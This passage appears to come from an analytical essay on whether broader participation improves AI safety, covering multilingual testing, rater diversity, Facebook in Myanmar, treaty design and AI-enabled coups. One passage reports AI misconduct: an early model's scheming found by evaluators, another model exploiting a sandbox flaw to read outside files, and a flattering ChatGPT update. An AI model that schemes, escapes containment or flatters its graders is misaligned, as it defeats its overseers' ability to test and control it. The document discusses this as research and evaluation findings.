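*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested fairly directly, in seven African languages, whether local knowledge adds anything beyond translation. Requests grounded in local culture drew more harmful answers than plain translations did, although they also drew more answers that missed the point. A test team that only translated its English questions would therefore have underestimated the danger.

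Developers still test in few languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September 2026 models reports tests of single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. That list includes none of the ten languages in *AfriGuard*.

### Do different testers notice different failures?

Red-teamers attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses, and they have been a narrow group. *STAR* (2024) notes that in earlier studies most red-teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that men often outnumbered women. None of the 22 red-teamers interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reported collaborating on this work with experts from outside computer science.

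Who checks an AI system for dangers matters only if different people would flag different things. The clearest example of such a difference comes from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), in which 104 people in the United States rated the safety of chatbot conversations. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user got back. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Women and men differed by only six percentage points.

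With so few raters, a rough 95% confidence interval for the racial gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points, and the researchers had picked the conversation as an illustration. But larger studies also find differences between groups. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), 40 people rated each of 990 conversations, and judgements differed significantly between raters from different regions. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), 630 raters of varied age, gender and ethnicity judged about 1,000 AI-generated images. Groups disagreed about how severe the harm was, and the differences depended on the type of harm.

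Trained specialists may notice more dangers than a varied crowd, though. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), specialists labelled 350 conversations that a mixed crowd had also judged. In 30% of the conversations, the specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Part of the gap may come from how researchers combine the crowd's answers, because a majority vote discards concerns that only a minority raises. Developers therefore gain little from recruiting varied raters if they then average away the disagreements.

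Developers also cannot easily substitute a model for the missing people. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that four language models were poor at predicting how raters from different cultures would judge the safety of a text.

These studies all concern ratings, which partly reflect values, so two raters can disagree about an output they have both seen. There is less evidence that varied testers find failures nobody had noticed. In an exercise organised by Singapore's government, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes in regional languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). This shows that local people can find many such failures, but measuring how many the developers' own testers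 would have missed would require a second team of those testers to work on the same models.

Asking people to look for insults to their own group can also harm them. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) describes an experiment with South Koreans who face stigma for attending provincial universities. They quickly became skilled at exposing a model's bias against them, but the work distressed them and lowered their opinion of their group.

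### Warnings from Myanmar

The best-documented case of outsiders seeing a grave danger first comes from social media. Facebook spread quickly through Myanmar once SIM cards became cheap in 2014, and many people there used the internet for little else. Facebook's ranking software, a form of AI, chose which posts each person saw and favoured those likely to get a reaction. Buddhist nationalists and the military used Facebook to stir up hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country.

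Several people told the company what was happening:

- In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian journalist, met a Facebook vice-president in California and described the hate speech against Muslims.
- In March 2014 Matt Schissler, an American working in Myanmar, warned Facebook staff that online hatred was feeding violence. That July, a false rape accusation spread on Facebook and set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died.
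- In May 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology centre in Yangon called Phandeeyar, told staff at headquarters that Facebook might come to play the part that radio had played in the Rwandan genocide.

Local organisations, including Phandeeyar, reported dangerous posts during these years. Yet in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing such posts, according to the Reuters investigation *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018). In 2017 the company removed posts containing a Burmese insult for Muslims, but it also removed posts about chickpeas and chairs because the Burmese words for both include the same syllables.

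On 25 August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. UN investigators called 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate.

In early September 2017, chain messages on Facebook Messenger told Buddhists in Myanmar that Muslims were about to attack them, and told Muslims that Buddhists were about to attack. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the company's systems had detected the messages. Six Myanmar organisations replied in an open letter in April 2018 that they were the "systems", since they had found the messages and reported them to Facebook themselves.

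Later inquiries largely agreed with the people who had given the warnings. The UN's fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hate and that the company's response had been slow and ineffective. In November that year, BSR, a consultancy hired by Facebook, concluded in *Human Rights Impact Assessment: Facebook in Myanmar* that the company had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence, and Facebook agreed. In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that Facebook's ranking software had actively spread the incitement and that the company knew or should have known. Another UN investigation found in 2024 that a hidden network of Facebook pages linked to the military had posted much of the hate speech.

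None of these inquiries measured how much of the violence would have happened without Facebook. The army planned and carried out the killings, and it had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook existed. But the warnings were specific, early and largely right. An engineer in California could not have found the danger by inspecting the ranking software, because it came from how the software worked in a country with a violent ethnic conflict and almost no one checking posts.

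Three of the best-known warnings to Facebook came from foreigners with experience of Myanmar, who could get a meeting with the company in California. The Rohingya themselves had far less access. Facebook had the information it needed by 2015 at the latest, but the people giving the warnings, like the tenants of Grenfell Tower, had no power to make anyone act on them.

### The case for a broader safety field

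The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, drew a general lesson from such problems in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that AI safety research had become too narrowly technical. Much of it aims to make systems reliably do what their makers intend. A system that does so can still cause great damage if its makers have bad incentives or the institutions around it are weak. Facebook's ranking software, for example, did its assigned job well but still caused damage.

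Lazar and Nelson therefore wanted researchers to study both AI and the people and institutions that use it, which they called a sociotechnical approach. They also argued that no group of experts should decide alone which risks count and whose values a safe system should follow. The editorial doesn't test whether broader teams find more dangers. Its argument also leaves the technical problem in place, because even a well-run institution would be in trouble if it couldn't control its AI system.

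*AI safety for everyone* (2025), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, makes a related case from a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Kasirzadeh also drew the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. The two found a great deal of safety research on practical problems in existing systems, such as models that fail when someone tampers with their input. They concluded that people who equate AI safety with preventing human extinction misdescribe the field. They think this framing also drives away potential contributors, misleads the public, and gives people who doubt the extinction scenarios a reason to resist safety measures.

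The review's choice of papers probably affects its findings, since researchers who study loss of control often publish outside journals, on company websites or as preprints. Its broad range of topics also doesn't imply a broad range of people, because the same few universities could produce papers on every subject it covers.

In February 2026, institutes from India, Brazil and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the New Delhi summit to try to change who does AI safety research. dig.watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) reports the network's founding argument that groups close to where people use AI can see risks that laboratory tests miss. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from maternal health. In some local languages, a woman whose waters have broken says something like "thrown away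 water", and a health chatbot that took this literally could miss an emergency.

The network's first five projects cover tests in more languages, a classification of gender-related harms, rules for public purchasing, evaluation methods that include effects on jobs, and AI tools for clinicians. These are plans, so we don't yet know what the network will find. At the launch, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft asked how anyone could extend such careful local work to thousands of languages. Even Masakhane, which had started earlier, was working on only about 50 of the more than 2,000 languages in Africa.

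Other advocates make larger claims on less evidence. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* (Podar, Baffour and colleagues) says the Global South can identify risks that richer countries overlook, and points to fraud and opaque pricing in African mobile banking. *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025) argues that general safety frameworks often miss local weaknesses. Its analogy is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated. Both arguments are plausible, but neither example involves an AI danger that local people found first.

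### From these failures to catastrophe

Myanmar is the strongest evidence that outsiders can give early warning of mass death. It also fits the first steps of accumulative risk, in which manipulation and distrust weaken a society until something sets off violence. It doesn't show the whole process, because Myanmar's state organised the killing rather than collapsing under the strain. The studies of chatbot ratings concern harms much further from catastrophe. Offensive answers may reduce trust over time, but nobody has measured how much they contribute to social breakdown.

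Weak protection in some languages could also let someone get help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. This would add much to the risk only if the model had enough knowledge to be dangerous, its safeguards failed in that language, and its answer was good enough to use. The results in *AfriGuard* suggest that these conditions seldom occur together. The most capable model tested had the smallest gap, while the models with the largest gaps often wrote garbled answers. The worst-protected models were also open-weight, so a skilled attacker could retrain them to remove their safeguards in any language.

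But that reasoning relies on tests of ordinary harms. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, says that tests for weapons and advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English, so there is little direct evidence for other languages. Native speakers would have to help fill the gap, but the forum points out that testers also need to know the chemistry or biology. Export laws may also restrict who can see the material. Few people meet all these requirements.

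Loss of control is even harder for users to observe. To learn whether a model deceives its testers or tries to escape its restrictions, someone must run it through many staged tasks and read the records of what it did, which takes technical skill and access to the model.

Among outsiders, independent evaluators have the best record of finding AI dangers that developers missed. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo found so much scheming that it advised the company not to release that version. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it. In 2026 an outside partner testing another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the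 incident as low in severity. Outsiders don't always find something new. When METR, another independent evaluator, tested whether Mythos 5.1 could speed up AI research, its findings matched Anthropic's own assessment.

These evaluators work outside the companies, but they are specialists, mostly in Britain and the United States, not marginalised people. Developers decide how much access to give them. Their findings support the case for independent testing, which a government could require without including any new country or community.

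Some countries with little AI industry are gaining the skills to find AI dangers. Kenya took part in a second joint exercise on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), run by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries* (Wiaterek and Perlo, 2025) suggests that regional bodies such as the African AI Council could pool scientists to work on potentially catastrophic risks. A Kenyan evaluator with full access to a model could be as useful as a British one, and would add to a small supply of skilled people.

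Data workers might also notice when a model starts to flatter its graders or hide its mistakes, because they read and grade huge numbers of model answers. Anthropic says that it uses crowd workers for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. OpenAI (2025) described something close to this in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Before it released an update to ChatGPT that April, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released the update anyway because its measurements and user trials looked good, then withdrew it within days because the model had become excessively flattering.

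Unlike most contractors in Nairobi, those testers were experts whom OpenAI had asked for an opinion. There seems to be no published case of an outsourced data worker discovering an early sign of loss of control. That is only weak evidence that they can't, since many work under confidentiality agreements, see only fragments of what a model does, and have nobody at the developer to tell.

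## Do AI rules work better when more countries help to write them?

Finding a danger early prevents harm only if governments and companies act on it, and some AI dangers would require many governments to act together. Advocates of inclusion expect countries to follow rules more faithfully if they helped to write them. If that is right, a few rich states could draft a treaty quickly, but other countries might not follow it.

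### Starting small or starting wide

Adan, in *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, set out both positions in 2023 for GovAI, a British research organisation. She gives three reasons why rich countries like to begin in small-group forums such as the G7:

- A few similar countries can agree faster, while a larger and more varied group may prolong the talks or derail them.
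- Most of the risk comes from the few countries with leading AI companies, so those countries could remove much of it by agreeing among themselves.
- Other countries may adopt the rules later. Many borrowed from the European Union's data protection law, and a plan for a global minimum tax rate that began in the OECD and the G20 now includes more than 130 countries.

Adan grants that these arguments have merit but thinks policymakers underrate the case for including many countries from the start. AI gets cheaper and technical knowledge spreads, so many countries that can't build a dangerous system today will probably be able to later. One careless government could then undo the other countries' work. Her example is biological design tools, which are AI models that help design proteins and other biological parts. They need relatively little computing power, so people in many countries may already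 be able to build harmful ones. If a single country lets someone publish a tool useful for making weapons, people everywhere can use it.

Adan argues that if countries will eventually have to join an agreement, it is better to involve them from the start. Governments that feel valued early are more likely to stay committed. Early drafts can also lock in ideas that newcomers find hard to accept. For example, a poorer country may see an agreement to stop the spread of technology as an attempt to hold back its own development.

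She also warns that countries shut out by the West may join a competing coalition. When she wrote, China had just announced an AI study group within BRICS, a bloc of emerging economies. China has since proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). That document recommends a system centred on the UN. One of the project's two leaders worked at Cambridge, and Brazilian and Russian researchers contributed, so it is hard to tell a rival coalition from an attempt at a universal one.

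Adan's remaining arguments, about expertise and fairness, don't depend on whether anyone complies.

### Which problems need every country?

The number of countries a rule needs depends on the problem. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems by whose efforts are needed to solve them. Some need only a "single best effort". If one country builds a system that can deflect an asteroid, everyone is safe. Others depend on the "weakest link", the state that contributes least. Smallpox was one of these, because the virus could have spread again from any country that still had it. Climate change depends on "aggregate efforts", since cutting a tonne of greenhouse gas emissions has the same effect wherever it happens.

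The table applies these categories to AI.

| Problem | Whose effort settles it | Countries needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a reliable test for deceptive models | The best single laboratory's, if it shares the method | One |
| Limiting how companies train frontier models | The least careful developer's | A few, for now |
| Stopping the publication of dangerous biological design tools | The least careful country's | Nearly all |
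| Catching people who misuse a model that anyone can download | The least careful country's | Nearly all |
| Slowing the decline of public trust | Everyone's combined | The more the better |

Limits on training are also a weakest-link problem, because one careful company can't make up for a reckless one. A small group of countries is enough only because so few companies can build frontier models. The group would have to include China, so the G7 would not be enough. Adding China would help a great deal with compliance, but it would not give a data labeller in Kenya any say in the rules.

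Podar and colleagues use the weakest-link argument to support including the Global South. They expect AI companies to move risky work to wherever the rules are loosest, as rich countries once shipped toxic waste to poor ones. They also cite the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, in which contaminated infant formula harmed some 300,000 children and other countries banned Chinese products. However, China already belonged to the international body that sets food standards, and the failure was in its domestic inspections.

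Smallpox also suggests that a country that is a weak link may need help more than a vote. Barrett (2007) points out in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that some countries could not eliminate the disease by themselves, so success depended on help from others. That help was hard to arrange, even though the benefits of eradication were more than 400 times the cost. According to Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, international donors gave $98 million, while the countries that still had the disease paid $200 million. A government that wants to stop people misusing AI but has no trained investigators is in a similar position.

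### How long a small group is enough

Rules for the leading companies can keep a dangerous ability from becoming widely available only until someone publishes an open-weight model that has it. After that, the developer can't recall the model or monitor how people use it. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones therefore gives a rough idea of how long a small group can control such an ability alone.

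Estimates come from government testers, including CAISI in the United States and, in Britain, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Independent figures include Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of research, and a comparison by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Date | Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
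| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| April 2026 | CAISI | General, for DeepSeek V4 Pro only | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a public closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind closed models.

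*How far behind are open models?* puts their lag at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. These figures exclude models that companies use internally before release, so a company may have had an ability for longer than the lag suggests.

A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model could thus be free to download three to ten months later. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. Controls on large data centres would then do little to contain that ability. Few treaties go from first meeting to legal force that quickly, so a small group that waits for the danger to appear before inviting everyone else will probably be too late.

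But the lag doesn't show that every country must join now. Only someone who can train a very capable model can publish one, and the leading open-weight models come from China and the United States. Those two governments could restrict most such releases until developers elsewhere caught up. So far, however, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Biological design tools are harder to contain because many more people could build them.

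Freely downloadable models also weaken the argument that rules written by a few countries will spread by themselves. Foreign companies follow European data law largely because they want European customers. Someone who posts a model online for free has less to lose by ignoring another country's rules.

### Does voting for a rule make people follow it?

If many countries must eventually comply with a rule, it matters whether helping to write it makes them more willing to follow it. People seem more likely to obey rules they helped to write. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite research in which farmers broke irrigation rules less often if they had written the rules themselves. However, farmers who get together to write rules may have been more cooperative to begin with.

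They designed their experiment to remove this problem. Participants in groups of four played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma on computers, each round with another member of their group. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the other player earned 10. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did.

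The group then voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the reward for doing so from 60 points to 48, which made cooperating the better choice if the other player cooperated too. Cooperating was still risky, because a player could expect to earn more points from it than from defecting only if they were at least about 94% sure that the other would cooperate.

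After the vote, the computer randomly counted or ignored the result. If it ignored the result, it randomly imposed the fine or left the game unchanged. Players learned whether there was a fine and whether their votes had decided this, then played ten more rounds. Dal Bó and colleagues could therefore compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it.

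The fine increased cooperation 40% more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The researchers also ruled out the explanation that players had simply learned from a successful vote how cooperative their group was.

This is good evidence that choosing a rule can itself change behaviour, though perhaps not everywhere. *The Democracy Effect*, a later analysis, confirmed the result with a different statistical method but found no such effect in another experiment, in which participants did real work.

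Treaties also differ from the game in ways that probably weaken the effect. One voter in a group of four is far more likely to decide the result than one state among nearly 200. The players voted on rules that they had to follow themselves, whereas diplomats negotiate AI rules that mostly bind companies. The computer collected every fine, but there is no world government to enforce treaties that way. Dal Bó and colleagues thought their results were most useful for small settings such as villages and workplaces.

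### Signing a treaty and ratifying it

In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 multilateral treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005. They expected diplomats who took part in negotiating a treaty to urge their governments to sign it, for two reasons. Diplomats want a text they helped to write to succeed, and after months of trading concessions they find it awkward to walk away from their counterparts.

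Signing a treaty commits a state not to undermine it, but in most cases the state takes on the full obligations only when it ratifies, often after a vote in parliament. Diplomats have little influence at that stage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the number of signatories to a convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131 in three months, but many signatories were slow to ratify it.

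Elsig and Milewicz measured participation by counting diplomats. For all 52 treaties they used the size of each country's UN mission in New York, and for 13 prominent ones they also used the size of its delegation to the negotiations. Each extra delegate at the negotiations made a state 1.5% to 5.3% more likely to sign, depending on the controls. States with large delegations were only 1.05 to 1.17 times as likely to sign as those with small ones.

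The study found no reliable effect on ratification. One model showed a link between delegation size and ratification, but it disappeared with further controls.

The study probably can't show even that participation led countries to sign. Elsig and Milewicz checked that delegation size didn't merely reflect a country's wealth or power. But a government that already wants a treaty has a reason to send more negotiators, and how much it wants the treaty is hard to measure. The study also stops at ratification, so it doesn't measure whether countries complied afterwards.

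Hungary, Austria and Australia took part in negotiating the UN's 2018 Global Compact for Migration, then refused to adopt it because of politics at home. Podar and colleagues offer the compact as evidence that agreements need buy-in from many countries, but it fits the treaty study better than it fits their argument for wider participation.

### The investment and anti-counterfeiting agreements

Adan's main historical evidence for early inclusion is two agreements that rich countries wrote largely among themselves. She writes that both "seemingly faltered" because being left out made other countries mistrustful.

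The Multilateral Agreement on Investment (MAI) would have protected foreign investors against unfair treatment and let them bring claims against governments. OECD members began negotiating it in 1995 and planned to invite other countries to join later. In 1997 a draft leaked, and campaigners attacked the power it would give to companies. The negotiators were also divided. France and Canada wanted exemptions for films and other cultural goods, and European governments objected to American sanctions on foreign companies that did business in Cuba. France withdrew in October 1998, and the talks ended soon after.

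The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) would have set stricter standards for enforcing trademarks and copyright. The United States, the European Union, Japan and eight other countries negotiated it between 2008 and 2010, mostly in secret. China and India, which had no part in the talks, criticised it at the World Trade Organization. Nearly all the negotiating parties signed. Then crowds in Poland and elsewhere in Europe protested that it threatened internet freedom, and in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. It needed six ratifications to take effect, but only Japan ratified it.

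Both agreements failed mainly because of opposition inside the negotiating countries. The excluded states disliked the agreements but could not stop them, so including more governments would probably not have saved either one. ACTA fits the pattern that Elsig and Milewicz found, in which negotiators sign an agreement and parliaments then refuse to approve it. It is better evidence for consulting the public and legislators early than for inviting more countries.

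Adan could still be right about what would have come next, because neither agreement lasted long enough for anyone to find out whether others would join. Both agreements offered outsiders new obligations and little in return beyond the hope of more investment and trade. Neither included a fund to help with the costs or a promise of technology.

### What brought China and India into the ozone treaty

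The Montreal Protocol won over reluctant countries. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed it in September 1987. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) cites it as proof that states can sometimes act swiftly and calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

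The Montreal Protocol started with few parties, but poorer countries were involved from the beginning. The UN ran the negotiations, any country could attend, and Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico and Senegal were among the first to sign. Small informal meetings within those open talks did much to produce agreement, according to the American negotiator Richard Benedick, whom Elsig and Milewicz cite.

China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. They used few CFCs per person, but both expected to make many more refrigerators, and that growth could have cancelled out much of other countries' cuts. The treaty already gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and it put countries that stayed out at a disadvantage by banning members from trading CFCs with them. Neither provision was enough for China and India, which wanted money to pay for the change and access to the substitutes that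 Western companies had developed.

In London in 1990, the members agreed to set up a fund of $160 million over three years, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

A seat in the negotiations had been available since before 1987, so that can't be what changed their minds. Money seems to have mattered most, given the timing and the extra sum that depended on their joining. The trade restrictions also helped, because countries that refused to join risked losing trade. The promise of technology probably mattered more than the technology actually delivered. The London agreement called for its transfer on fair terms, but Indian companies later complained that the owners of the substitutes charged too much. Since the fund, the promise of technology and the threat of lost trade all applied at once, nobody can say exactly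 how much each contributed.

Participation did matter in running the fund. Developing countries got half the seats on its governing committee, and major decisions needed a majority of both the rich and the developing members. This gave developing countries a joint veto, which ranks high on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, and reason to believe the money would arrive.

Every UN member state eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and members have phased out nearly all the chemicals it first covered. But in 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. China had been a member for more than 25 years by 2018, and only air measurements exposed the breach. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

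Wide membership without such incentives achieves less. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also came from UN talks open to all, but Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), judged that it gave key countries no incentive to join and members almost none to comply. He argues that treaties have to be self-enforcing, so that each country gains by joining and complying, because there is no world government to enforce them.

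Barrett also counts the ozone layer among the relatively easy cases. Protecting it depended on combined effort, so every tonne of CFCs that the first members gave up did some good even before China and India joined. AI looks harder, partly because a single release of dangerous model weights could undo years of restraint by everyone else.

The fund also paid countries to replace a harmful product with a safer one. With AI, the reward many governments want is access to the technology itself. Giving them frontier model weights to win their support for a treaty could spread the danger the treaty was supposed to limit. Access to a closed model, which its developer can monitor and withdraw, would be closer to the safer product the fund paid for, but it would leave those governments dependent on the company that provides it.

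## Does leaving decisions to a few people create catastrophic risk?

A government that gets its frontier AI from one foreign company has to trust the people who run that company. Some advocates of inclusion see this kind of dependence as a catastrophic risk in itself and want more people to have the power to say no.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) made the best-known version of this case in *Democratising Risk*, which they later revised as a book chapter (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). When they wrote it, both worked at university institutes that study existential risk, so they were criticising their own field. They argue that a small group's values shape which dangers it takes seriously, and that its responses to those dangers can do great harm. The worst responses, they say, involve emergency powers, which governments are slow to give up. They conclude that ordinary citizens should debate and approve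 policies meant to prevent catastrophe.

### Whose values decide what counts as a danger?

The study of existential risk grew out of Nick Bostrom's work in the early 2000s. Bostrom defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or anything else that permanently stops our descendants from reaching "technological maturity", roughly the greatest possible control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction through nuclear war.

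Cremer and Kemp trace this view to three beliefs: that technology should carry us beyond human limits, that a larger total of happiness is always better, and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. They doubt that many people hold all three. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes the second belief.

That shows the outlook is unusual, but not that it has led anyone to misjudge a danger. Cremer and Kemp accept that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction, so their point matters more for choices on which people's values differ than for the risk of a runaway AI system. For example, someone who sees slow technological progress as a catastrophe will consider a long ban on advanced AI dangerous, while others will see it as a precaution.

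They also claim that a more varied group would judge risks more accurately. They base this on Hong and Page's theorem and Landemore's use of it, so the claim has the same weaknesses as the theorem.

### When the response is the danger

Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the harm that people may do while trying to prevent harm. Their main example is a 2019 paper in which Bostrom imagined an invention so destructive and easy to make that only constant surveillance could save civilisation. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers would watch the recordings and send police or drones to stop a crime.

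Bostrom meant this for a world in which such an invention exists. But he published it in a policy journal and listed its policy implications, and Cremer and Kemp fear that an aspiring autocrat could use it. They add that the states and technology companies best able to run such surveillance are often the ones building dangerous technology. This is a good reason not to let the same people decide both which dangerous technologies to build and how to respond to the risks. However, Cremer and Kemp don't compare the risks of a narrow group's response with those of a broad group's, which might be too late or too weak.

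Emergency powers let a government temporarily set aside ordinary laws. In *Emergencies*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) cite Rafael Trujillo, who declared martial law in the Dominican Republic after a hurricane and built a dictatorship that lasted about thirty years. Cremer and Kemp cite the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They link it to PRISM, the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, but PRISM rests on a 2008 law. The government's bulk collection of phone records is a better example because it relied on the Patriot Act. Congress ended the collection in 2015, after Snowden's leak and a court ruling against it. But Congress had also passed the act, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate, so a legislature may be a poor check when its members are frightened too.

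Most governments seem to keep to the letter of their emergency laws. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) judged 115 of 853 emergency declarations unlawful, about 13%. Autocracies broke their constitutions more often than democracies did. But *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that during the pandemic, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. Neither finding shows how often lawful emergencies drag on, though some do. American presidents were still renewing the national emergency of September 2001 in 2025.

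### Do emergency powers cost lives?

In the 2021 study, Bjørnskov and Voigt measured the emergency powers that constitutions grant, whether or not anyone uses them. Cremer and Kemp, however, cite an early version as showing that the more emergency provisions a leader uses, the more people die in natural disasters. Bjørnskov and Voigt scored each country from 0 to 1 on whether its leader could dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the press during an emergency. They then compared the scores with deaths from natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, allowing for national income, the number of people affected and other differences.

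Bjørnskov and Voigt's main estimate implies about 2.2 times as many deaths at the top of the scale as at the bottom. A difference of one standard deviation, which is more typical between countries, is associated with about 16% more deaths. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power.

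If so, we would expect the powers to do more harm when a government had declared an emergency. The study found no significant difference, but its estimate was imprecise. Countries with sweeping emergency clauses may also have other, unmeasured problems, such as incompetent local officials. And civilian and military autocracies did not have significantly more deaths than parliamentary democracies. The study therefore provides only weak evidence that concentrated power causes deaths in disasters, and no evidence that a leader needs sweeping powers to save lives.

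### One person's power over nuclear weapons

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement. Officers check only that the order really comes from the president. Cremer and Kemp, following the scholar Elaine Scarry, see this as an example of how fear of catastrophe produces autocratic power. They quote Richard Nixon's boast that he could pick up a telephone and seventy million people would be dead in twenty-five minutes.

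The US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began partly as a check on the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki in 1945, Harry Truman ordered the military not to use another atomic bomb without his permission. Later, Soviet missiles could arrive in about half an hour, which was a reason to let presidents order a strike without consulting anyone. That reason applies only to an attack already under way, but the president can also order a first strike, when there might well be time to ask Congress.

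No president has used a nuclear weapon since Truman, so sole authority has not caused a catastrophe. But eighty years is too short to show that it is safe. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% each year, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without one.

In October 1962, by some accounts, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo while under pressure from American warships near Cuba. In these accounts, Vasily Arkhipov, another officer who happened to be on board, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close the captain came to firing. If the story is true, one person with the standing to refuse was enough to stop the captain, and that person was himself a senior officer.

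### How AI could weaken existing checks

Anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many other people to obey. A coup attempt by Soviet hardliners in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

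They describe three ways this could happen:

- A head of state or of a company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a model that the army or the civil service later adopts.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for strategy, weapons design or cyberattacks.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to build models that refuse to help with a coup, independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and several separate institutions to have access to the best systems. By their argument, the people who hold these checks must not answer to the would-be ruler and must be able to inspect a model. A legislature with its own technical staff could meet both conditions. A public consultation might help decide what the rules should forbid, but it couldn't serve as this kind of check.

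*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a possible catastrophe in which people permanently lose control over their future without anyone plotting it or any AI system rebelling. Governments and companies have looked after people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does most of this work, they would lose less by neglecting people. A state that raises most of its money from AI companies, for example, has more reason to please those companies than to please its voters. The companies could then use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which would make the change harder to reverse.

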